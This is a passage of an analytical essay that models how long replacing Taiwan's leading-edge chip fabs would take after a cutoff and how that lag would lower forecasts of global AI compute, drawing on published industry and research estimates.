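| New fabs | 1 fab: 7,000, months 71–95 | 3 fabs: 36,000, months 48–66 | 5 fabs: 95,000, months 33–45 |

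Adding the sources together gives the supply curve:

| Years after the loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 26,000 | 87,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 58,000 | 153,000 |
| 4 | 22,000 | 80,000 | 224,000 |
| 5 | 28,000 | 104,000 | 224,000 |
| 6 | 31,000 | 116,000 | 224,000 |

In the middle case, AI companies get back to the 2025 level of about 33,000 wafers a month after 28 months, and back to 80,000 after four years. In the high case, they get back to 80,000 after two years. In the low case, they have only 38,000 after eight years.

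New fabs don't affect the four-year figure, because they only begin volume production in month 48. For AI chips, the time it takes to build a new fab therefore matters less than how soon the half-built fabs open and who gets their wafers. If governments gave AI companies 80 percent of the wafers from the half-built fabs instead of 50, those companies would be back at 80,000 in about three years.

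Replacing everything that Taiwan's leading-edge fabs make is a much larger job. Taiwan produced roughly 210,000 to 260,000 wafers a month at 3 to 5 nanometers in 2025, and its output has grown since. The eight fabs in the middle case make the equivalent of 192,000 wafers a month when all of them are running at full capacity, in month 66.

These figures also assume that there is enough capacity to package the chips. At the 2025 ratio of about one and a half packaging wafers to each logic wafer, 80,000 logic wafers a month would need 120,000 packaging wafers, close to TSMC's entire CoWoS goal. If plants outside Taiwan could handle only 60,000 packaging wafers a month by year four, half of the replacement logic wafers would have to wait for packaging. The high case would need more than 300,000 packaging wafers a month, so packaging would almost certainly limit it.

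### Delays that share a cause

The low case assumes every step is slow. If three steps each had a one-in-ten chance of going that badly, and the delays were independent, the chance of all three going badly would be one in a thousand. But a war that kept TSMC's engineers in Taiwan would slow tool installation, lower yields and delay the next fab. If one problem causes all the delays, the chance of all three rises toward one in ten.

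For n steps that follow one another, each with a standard deviation of s months and a correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

SD = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If three steps each have a standard deviation of six months, the standard deviation of their total is about 10 months when the delays are independent, 15 months when each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 18 months when they are perfectly correlated. Independent delays also partly cancel out across fabs, since one may open early when another is late, but a shortage of parts at ASML would delay most fabs at once. A forecaster who estimates each step separately and treats the errors as independent will therefore get too narrow a range.

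### What published estimates measure

The most often quoted figure is three to five years. Wei uses it for the time to build and ramp up one TSMC fab. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* (2025) gives the same range for a fab to become operational if labor, materials and equipment are all available. Both figures are for one fab and don't account for how many the world would need.

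BCG and SIA (2021), the consulting firm and the American chipmakers' trade group, estimated that if all of Taiwan's foundries were permanently lost, building enough capacity elsewhere to replace them could take "a minimum of three years" and $350 billion. They also wrote that one fab takes two to four years to build, so the three-year minimum assumes that companies build all the fabs at once. At $20 billion each, the money would pay for about 17 fabs. BCG and SIA allow for 3,000 to 6,000 employees per fab, so the new fabs would need 50,000 to 100,000 people, most of them skilled technicians.

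In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) estimate that replacement would take two to five years. They relied mainly on a tabletop exercise with officials and industry representatives, which they didn't design to estimate construction times. They call their assumptions about tools, permits and labor optimistic. Their estimate covers only building and equipping the fabs. Adding the one to two years that Wei allows for ramping up gives a total of three to seven years. The researchers finished their work in August 2022, before TSMC had trouble installing tools in Arizona.

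*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much longer estimate. It repeats a 2022 prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The argument is that engineering knowledge and toolmaking capacity would take decades to recover, and that even Intel's and Samsung's fabs can't run without Taiwanese inputs.

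The prediction depends mostly on that last premise. In September 2025 the United States alone had capacity for about 370,000 twelve-inch logic wafers a month below 20 nanometers, all far more advanced than anything from the early 2000s. World production could fall that far only if most fabs outside Taiwan also stopped. The prediction was also made before TSMC was making N4 chips in Arizona. A war that closed fabs in South Korea and Japan and cut off the toolmakers might do that much damage, but it would be a much larger disaster than the loss of Taiwan alone.

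Peacetime projections are slower than the emergency estimates because nobody is trying to replace Taiwan. I-Connect007's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* reports a later SIA and BCG projection that the American share of capacity below 10 nanometers will rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it covers |
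|---|---|---|---|
| Wei: 3–5 years | Start of construction | Fab has ramped up | One TSMC fab |
| IntelliNews: 3–5 years | Not stated | Fab is operational | One advanced fab |
| BCG and SIA: at least 3 years | Permanent loss of Taiwan | Enough capacity exists | All Taiwanese foundries |
| Martin and colleagues: 2–5 years | Loss of Taiwan | Fabs are built and equipped | All of Taiwan's chip production |
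| 2022 prediction: perhaps 15 years | Loss of Taiwan's chip industry | Output rises above early-2000s levels | World microprocessor production |
| SIA and BCG projection: 10 years | 2022 | 2032 | 28 percent of world capacity below 10 nanometers |

Percentages can mislead in the same way as years. The Trump administration wants domestic fabs to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. For this, *All-In on AI* cites a Reuters story whose headline gives Taiwan's view that shifting 40 percent of chip capacity to the United States is "impossible". These are shares of different quantities, so the United States could in principle reach its goal without the shift that Taiwan rules out. Another Stimson Center analysis says that American fabs are unlikely to replace Taiwanese production "in the foreseeable future".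 That timeframe is too vague to test, but the claim fits the numbers above.

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates output instead of time. In a March 2026 interview, he guessed that without Taiwan, Intel and Samsung could supply chips for 10 or perhaps 20 gigawatts of new AI data centers a year, instead of hundreds by the end of the decade. He also said that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin takes about 55,000 N3 wafers and 6,000 N5 wafers. At that rate, 10 to 20 gigawatts a year would take 51,000 to 102,000 wafers a month, about what the middle case reaches between years three and five. That is more than the four largest buyers used for AI chips in 2025, though Patel called it "nothing", and it is small compared with the growth he expects.

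### Testing the assumptions

Most estimates assume that TSMC's engineers can help. If they can't, yields at the half-built and new fabs might reach only 50 percent of TSMC's level instead of 80. AI companies would then need five and a half years, rather than four, to get back to 80,000 wafers a month, even if every fab opened on time.

Patel's interviewer asked whether flying all of TSMC's process engineers out of Taiwan would remove much of the risk. Patel replied that the engineers would bring the know-how but still have to rebuild the capacity, which would take a long time. That is true of new fabs, but at the half-built ones the main problem could be the shortage of experienced people, and flying the engineers out might save a year or more.

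The engineers would also need TSMC's process recipes. If the complete N3 data existed only in Taiwan, even the engineers who wrote it would have to reconstruct part of it.

Losing a single material can delay production as long as losing a fab. BCG and SIA give the example of C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips and some advanced logic. A fab calibrated for it can't use another gas. BCG and SIA estimate that if one of the three largest suppliers, in Japan, Russia and South Korea, disappeared for good, flash memory production could stay limited for two to three years. None of the three is in Taiwan, but losing a chemical made only in Taiwan could limit logic chip production in the same way. If all the fabs outside Taiwan had to stop for six months while they qualified a substitute, the whole supply curve would shift six months later.

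Toolmakers also depend on Taiwan, which Patel describes as a circular problem: replacing Taiwan's fabs takes machines that contain Taiwanese chips. He adds that lithography machines don't use very advanced chips and that toolmakers have some other suppliers. ASML also builds fewer than a hundred EUV machines a year, so it needs few chips compared with the phone or car industry. Giving toolmakers first claim on the remaining chips would probably be among the most useful things governments could do.

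Estimates for one fab also leave out the effect of everyone ordering tools at once. A fab with 30,000 wafer starts a month needs about nine EUV machines in the middle case given earlier, or 13 at Patel's rate of 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime. The eight fabs in the worked example therefore need 72 to 104, minus any that ASML has already delivered. If ASML expands output in both 2027 and 2028, and TSMC keeps the 43 percent share that TD Cowen's analyst forecast for 2027, TSMC will receive about 84 machines over those two years. Most of the machines for the eight fabs could therefore come from orders TSMC would have placed anyway.

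Two things could make this calculation wrong. If a shortage of parts left ASML's output 40 percent below plan, TSMC's share over two years would be about 50 machines, enough for four or five fabs. Governments might also compete to have fabs built in their own countries. Splitting the machines evenly among allies would lengthen the lag, because a machine sent to a half-built fab with trained staff would produce chips years earlier than one sent to a country just starting to build.

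Older processes could add capacity that most estimates leave out. Patel's interviewer noted that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip, does about a third as many 16-bit calculations per second as the newer B100. If the gap is that small, older production lines would be worth using. Patel thinks the real gap is larger, because big models run on many chips at once and lose time and power moving data between them. He cites two Chinese models that run far better on Blackwell chips, such as the B100, than on the previous generation, Hopper.

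But Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometer process, so a newer node can't be the reason for that difference. Better packaging and faster links between chips are more likely reasons, and designers could use both with older silicon. Patel himself says companies might go back to 7 nanometers if they were desperate enough for compute. They would first have to design a modern chip for the old process, so the 7-nanometer lines would help in the third year of a shortage rather than the first.

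### How much time could an emergency program save?

AI companies could afford to pay more to get chips sooner. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion, while the EUV machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add only a little more than 2 percent to the total, so AI companies could outbid almost anyone for tools, builders and the wafers that would otherwise go to Apple.

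Governments could decide who gets the remaining chips. In the RAND exercise, after a Chinese quarantine cut off Taiwan's chips, participants from government and industry wanted Washington to allocate scarce fab capacity. The worked example suggests allocation could matter more to AI companies than faster fab construction. It could also hurt them if officials put weapons, cars and hospitals ahead of data centers.

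A crash program might not speed things up much, because TSMC already has plenty of money and its spending still takes years to produce chips. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei as saying that this would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027, and that he expected the rest in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has the best engineers in the industry and builds mostly in Taiwan, where construction is fastest. An emergency program in Texas or Arizona would have to move faster than TSMC with less experienced people.

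Extra money also can't quickly expand the very small groups of specialists that some of the work depends on. Patel believes that Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, has fewer than a thousand people on that work, and that training more would take a long time. Money also can't do much to shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab.

The time saved also depends on when the tools arrive. In the United States, permits ordinarily take 17 months and construction takes 24, so a new fab is ready for tools in month 41. If waivers cut permitting to four months and night shifts cut construction to 18, the fab is ready in month 22, 19 months sooner. But if the tools don't arrive until month 30, the building sits empty for eight months and the time saved falls to 11 months.

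None of this can start until somebody commits the money. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, as Stratechery points out, so an unneeded fab keeps losing money after demand falls. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, during the first rush of demand for AI chips. If Taiwan were blockaded, a company would have to decide whether to spend $20 billion on a fab that might have no customers if Taiwan's output came back. If companies waited a year to see how the blockade ended, the new fabs would open a year later. A government could shorten that wait by promising to buy the fabs' output even if Taiwan recovered.

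## How much the lag changes a forecast of AI compute

Losing Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips but leave the ones already in data centers running. A compute forecast therefore has two parts, the stock of all AI computing power sold so far and the flow that chipmakers add each year. The lag matters so much because the flow has been growing very fast.

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, where both work, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

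### A stock and a flow

Let the flow on the day Taiwan's output stops be 1 unit a year, and let it grow by a factor g each year. After t years without a disruption, the flow is g^t. Adding up all the chips sold until then gives the stock:

stock = g^t ÷ ln g

With g = 2.5, the stock at the cutoff is 1 ÷ 0.916, or 1.09. The computing power of all the AI chips ever sold therefore equals about 13 months of sales at the current rate, and 60 percent of it comes from chips less than a year old.

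Actual sales fit this well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold by the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, up from about 16 million three months earlier. (One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100.) That increase of 4 million in a quarter is a rate of 16 million a year, or about 18 million a year by the end of the quarter if sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. The stock at the end of 2025 was therefore equal to 1.1 years of sales at that final rate.

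Now suppose 10 percent of the flow continues at a constant level after the cutoff and nobody retires any chips. The stock then grows by only 0.1 a year.

| Years after the cutoff | Stock on trend | Stock after the cutoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 | None |
| 1 | 2.73 | 1.19 | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 6.82 | 1.29 | 5.3-fold |
| 3 | 17.1 | 1.39 | 12-fold |
| 4 | 42.6 | 1.49 | 29-fold |
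| 5 | 107 | 1.59 | 67-fold |

The stock of AI compute hardly changes after the cutoff, so nearly all of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen. Each extra year of lag multiplies the shortfall by a little less than 2.5.

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so chipmakers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million by the end of that year. Three more years on trend would bring it to 830 million at the end of 2029. If Taiwan's output stopped at the start of 2027, the stock at the end of 2029 would be 68 million instead.

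A shortfall can also be expressed as a delay:

delay = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln g

Three years after the cutoff, the world would have one-twelfth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Without the cutoff, it would have reached that amount three months in, so the delay is 2.7 years.

### What happens when output returns

After a three-year lag, output that had caught up with the trend would be 15.6 times as large as output that had only returned to its level on the day of the loss. The next table shows four recoveries over the following two years.

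| Output after three years | Stock in year five | Shortfall | Delay in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to its old level and stays there | 3.4 | 31-fold | 3.8 years, still growing |
| Returns to its old level, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 7.1 | 15-fold | 3 years, permanent |
| Returns to the trend's year-two level, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 37 | 2.9-fold | 14 months, falling toward 12 |
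| Returns at once to trend | 91 | 15 percent | 2 months, shrinking |

In the last row, the world never makes up the 15.7 units of chips it missed during the three years. That loss equals nearly all of the trend stock in year three but only 15 percent of it in year five. With growth this fast, old losses soon stop mattering. Permanently lower output is much worse, because the stock then never catches up.

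An immediate return to trend would require replacement fabs with far more capacity than Taiwan had when production stopped. Even if Taiwan's fabs survived a three-year blockade and reopened, they would have missed three years of expansion, so the second row is closer to what would happen.

Chip designers, however, could keep working during the blockade. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes that AI chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power each year from the same area of silicon. At that rate, the pre-blockade number of wafers would provide about 2.5 times as much compute after three years, which would take a year off the delay. But part of the improvement comes from newer process nodes. Dean attributes a 1.7-fold gain in Rubin to the move from N4 to N3, and designers wouldn't get such gains from fabs that had been shut.

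Replacement fabs would also open gradually. In the middle case of the previous section's supply curve, AI companies lose 80,000 wafers a month and need four years to recover that monthly supply. The table below shows the model's results with that curve, assuming the 80,000 wafers are the 90 percent of the flow that is lost. One version uses the same chips throughout, and the other improves them by 35 percent a year.

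| Years after the loss | Stock on trend | Stock with the same chips | Stock with better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 43 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 107 | 4.1 | 9.9 |

By year five, the shortfall is 26-fold if chips stay the same and 11-fold if they improve, equivalent to delays of 3.6 and 2.6 years. The delay is still growing in both cases, even though the lag is over, because the replacement fabs add capacity much more slowly than the trend requires. Designers who have to move to Samsung or Intel, or go back to Blackwell, would probably fall between these two cases.

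### The trend can't last five years

The 67-fold shortfall is arithmetically correct but doesn't belong in a forecast, because it assumes that the flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. After five years, the flow would be 98 times its current size. Better chips would supply a factor of 4.5 at Dean's rate, and more wafers would have to supply the other factor of 22. AI companies would then need about 1.7 million wafers a month, up from 80,000, but Taiwan made no more than 260,000 a month at 3 to 5 nanometers in 2025.

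At the low end, Dean expects limits on wafer production to slow growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, or 1.7-fold in computing power once better chips are included. At the high end, Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

The next table gives the shortfall three years after the cutoff for several growth rates and surviving shares. Every cell is calculated from a stock of 1.09 at the cutoff, since only future growth is uncertain.

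| Growth without a disruption | Nothing survives | 10% survives | 30% survives | 50% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year | 7.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 16 | 12 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 3.3-fold | 28 | 22 | 15 | 12 |

The 10 percent share is a guess. Chinese fabs, Samsung's lines for Groq's chips and TSMC's first Arizona fab would still be running, although Arizona's AI wafers would need packaging elsewhere. If the share were zero, the shortfall at 2.5-fold growth would rise from 12 to 16. A share above 30 percent would require either much more capacity abroad before the cutoff or a disruption that stopped only some of Taiwan's fabs.

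Growth has the larger effect. Moving from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold growth halves the shortfall, and over five years cuts it from 67-fold to 16-fold. The delay depends less on growth. With 10 percent surviving, three lost years leave the world 2.7 years behind at 2.5-fold growth and about the same at 3.3-fold. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth trend can therefore be more confident about the delay than about the shortfall.

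### Old chips, stockpiles and power

Dean assumes that chips are usable for about four years. While the stock is growing fast, retiring chips at that age hardly changes it, because chips more than four years old make up under 3 percent of the total. But after a cutoff, if owners retired every chip at four years, the stock would fall below its starting level within three years, and the shortfall at that point would be 17-fold instead of 12-fold.

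Owners would have good reason to keep old chips, though. They usually replace a working accelerator because a newer one does more with the same power and space, but after a cutoff they would have few newer ones to buy. They would have to retire chips only when they broke down, and they could take spare parts from machines that had failed.

Compute in operation would also keep growing for a while after sales stopped. Epoch AI assumes data centers take a quarter or two to install new chips and start using them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, probably only 12 to 16 million were running. If Taiwan had stopped producing chips then, operators could have increased their working compute by 25 to 67 percent by installing the chips they had already bought.

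Losing Taiwan's chips would reduce AI compute by less than the trend suggests if a shortage of power or money would have stopped the growth anyway. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock would reach about 5.2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2031. Dean expects each H100-equivalent to need 550 watts in 2027, including cooling, and energy efficiency to improve 1.26-fold a year. At those rates, the chips would draw about 1,100 gigawatts in 2031, close to the 1,350 gigawatts he projects for the whole US power system in 2027.

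So far, wafer supply has limited AI compute more than power has. TSMC's C.C. Wei said, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption" (quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2026). Losing Taiwan would make wafers scarcer, while power plants and data centers already under construction would continue to open, so operators could probably install new chips quickly once chip supply recovered.

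### Which compute, and what people do with it

Measuring only processing power may understate the loss. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as processing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips both calculate and move data faster, and running a large model depends on both. If that pace held for another year, the world would have about four times as much agent capacity after 12 months without a cutoff as with one, compared with 2.3 times as much processing power. One year of growth is too little evidence to extend the comparison further.

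A leading AI company has only part of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers used less than half. After a cutoff, these companies could still grow by renting chips now used to recommend videos or run smaller firms' models. A developer that doubled its share of the world's compute would make up for about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Dean's forecast for the leading company already includes this kind of shift. The company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold.

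Software would improve too, because companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI points out. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Dean's forecast supplements, attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses this split to rerun the scenario with less compute.

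Taken literally, the split means that AI would progress half as fast if compute stopped growing, but this ignores that researchers need chips to test new algorithms. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 4 percent of its compute for research experiments in 2024 and 35 percent by late 2027, when AI systems do much of the research and lack enough chips for their experiments. If he is right, a fixed stock of chips would slow software progress too. A forecaster can assume that software would keep improving at its old pace for a few months, but it would be much riskier to assume that for five years.

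### What published forecasts assume about Taiwan

Dean expected the stock of AI compute to reach 18 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. He forecasts 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million for the end of 2027. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the chips in his calculation, but he doesn't include a scenario in which Taiwan's fabs stop producing.

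Dean forecasts that chipmakers will produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 60 million in 2027, so they would be producing about 39 million a year at the start of 2027. If Taiwan's output stopped then and total production fell to a tenth of that rate, the stock at the end of 2027 would be 44 million rather than 100 million.

Dean also thought in April 2025 that AI would use no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. The 2027 estimate for N3 cited earlier is more than twice that.

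Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on Dean's work but expects slower growth. It forecasts that global AI compute will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold because chipmakers can't get enough EUV machines. With improvements in energy efficiency, computing power would roughly double each year on average.

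Its figures don't include a disruption in Taiwan either. As a check, it estimates that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031 and that half of them could make the chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI compute. That count is worldwide, so a forecaster modeling a disruption in Taiwan could start by subtracting the machines there, which would lower the ceiling on AI compute well before 2031.

Epoch AI's growth figures measure past growth, so they don't need an assumption about war. But anyone who extends them into the future is assuming that Taiwan will keep producing chips normally, as it did in every year of the data. Epoch AI also estimates Nvidia's chip sales from its revenue and prices. Prices would jump if Taiwan's supply were cut off, so this method would overcount chips unless its users updated the prices immediately.

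When Epoch AI does look ahead, it mostly discusses economics. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see returns before paying for each larger step, and that bigger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI has directly examined one threat to Taiwan's supply, which is whether fuel prices after the war in Iran could close chip fabs. It concluded that power prices in Asia would have to rise well over tenfold to close them, compared with a rise of about 70 percent at the time.

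### The forecast that includes a war

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten conditions for it to arrive by then, estimate the probability of each one given the ones before, and multiply the probabilities.

One condition is that no war derails progress. They put the chance of a severe war at 40 percent and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043 at 75 percent, for a combined risk of 30 percent. Their main example is an invasion of Taiwan. They argue that even if it didn't start a wider war, the resulting sanctions would shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

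A compute forecast shouldn't use the 40 percent directly, because it covers every kind of severe war over about 20 years and applies only to worlds already on course for AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think countries in those worlds would be more likely to fight, for fear of being left behind. Spread evenly over 20 years, the 40 percent comes to about 2.5 percent a year.

The 75 percent is hard to get from lost chips alone. Suppose that AGI would otherwise have been equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years through 2043, and that a war comes before all of them. A three-year delay would push only 30 percent of the arrivals past 2043. Reaching 75 percent would take a delay of seven and a half years, which would fit a world war that destroyed fabs and power grids in several countries, but not the middle case of the supply curve.

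The risk of war also has little effect on their final estimate. Removing it completely would raise the estimate only from 0.4 percent to about 0.6 percent, because several other conditions also have low probabilities.

### A war that isn't about AI

Most AI forecasts that mention a conflict over Taiwan assume it would be about AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, China considers invading or blockading the island because the United States is ahead in compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China has long wanted Taiwan for other reasons and could act before either government pays much attention to advanced AI. According to the post, forecasters may leave such shocks out of a model, but they should say so and estimate how likely they are.

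The post gives prediction-market odds of about 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, and suggests the first may be a little high. Those odds are out of date by December 2026. They also cover only invasion, while a compute forecast depends on whether chip exports stop. A blockade could stop exports without an invasion, and a short invasion scare might not stop them at all.

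In the story *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026 and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks for a new version of the *AI 2027* compute forecast in which the United States loses its Taiwanese supply and China catches up. Scenarios like these can show what a disruption might lead to, but readers can't tell from them how far to lower the main forecast.

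The usual reply is that the chips may come too late to matter. The LessWrong post concedes that its argument carries less weight for anyone confident that superintelligence will arrive before 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in the comments that the post made his expected dates sound later than they were.

Those forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down.

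If they are right, losing Taiwan in 2028 couldn't delay that milestone. A cutoff in January 2027 would also have little effect on a milestone that arrived in June. By then, the stock of chips measured by sales would be 1.5-fold below trend, but data centers would still be installing chips they had already bought.

The reply is weaker for the period after the milestone. A company with automated researchers would want many more chips to run them and test their ideas, and everyone who wants to use the resulting AI would need many more chips too. A cutoff in 2028 would then limit how fast AI spread through the economy, even after the milestone had been reached.

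The weight the reply deserves also depends on how far away the milestone is. If the chance of a cutoff is a constant 5 percent each year, the chance that a cutoff comes before the milestone is 5 percent for a milestone one year away, 23 percent for five years and 40 percent for ten. Someone who thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or in the mid-2030s still has to plan for a substantial chance that the cutoff comes first.

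### Reporting two figures

A forecaster should publish one figure that assumes no disruption and another that weights each outcome by its probability. For example, suppose the stock of AI compute is 50 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and, without disruption, would double every year to reach 400 million at the end of 2029. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of a cutoff at the start of each year, that a cutoff would reduce the flow of new compute to 10 percent of its undisrupted level, and that no replacement output would arrive before 2030.

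| Cutoff | Probability | Stock at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 400 million |
| Start of 2027 | 5.0% | 60 million |
| Start of 2028 | 4.8% | 114 million |
| Start of 2029 | 4.5% | 214 million |
| **Weighted average** | | **361 million** |

The forecaster could then write, "I expect 400 million H100-equivalents if Taiwan's fabs keep running. I put the chance of a cutoff by then at 14 percent, and if it happens I expect between 60 and 214 million. My average across all cases, weighted by probability, is 361 million." Publishing only the average would hide that 361 million isn't a likely outcome in any of the four cases.

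The example also shows that a rough estimate of the lag is enough to forecast average compute, but planning for the disruption itself requires a good one. If output returned to its old level after one year and then doubled annually as before, the stock after a cutoff in 2027 would be 203 million instead of 60 million, but the weighted average would rise only from 361 million to 373 million. Because compute can't fall below zero, a 14 percent chance of disruption can never lower the average by more than 14 percent, whether the lag is three years or fifteen.

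The lag affects forecasts of dates differently, because a delay has no upper limit. If a cutoff delays the 400 million mark by about as long as the lag, a 14 percent chance of a three-year lag makes the average date five months later. The same chance of a fifteen-year lag makes it more than two years later. The median date barely changes in either case.

Simple weighting assumes that the risk of a cutoff doesn't depend on the pace of AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect rapid progress to make war more likely, and the LessWrong post also says that AI could change China's decision about whether and when to invade. If so, a cutoff is most likely in the futures where compute would grow fastest. A forecaster who believes this should give those futures a higher annual risk, which lowers the weighted average further than a flat 5 percent does.
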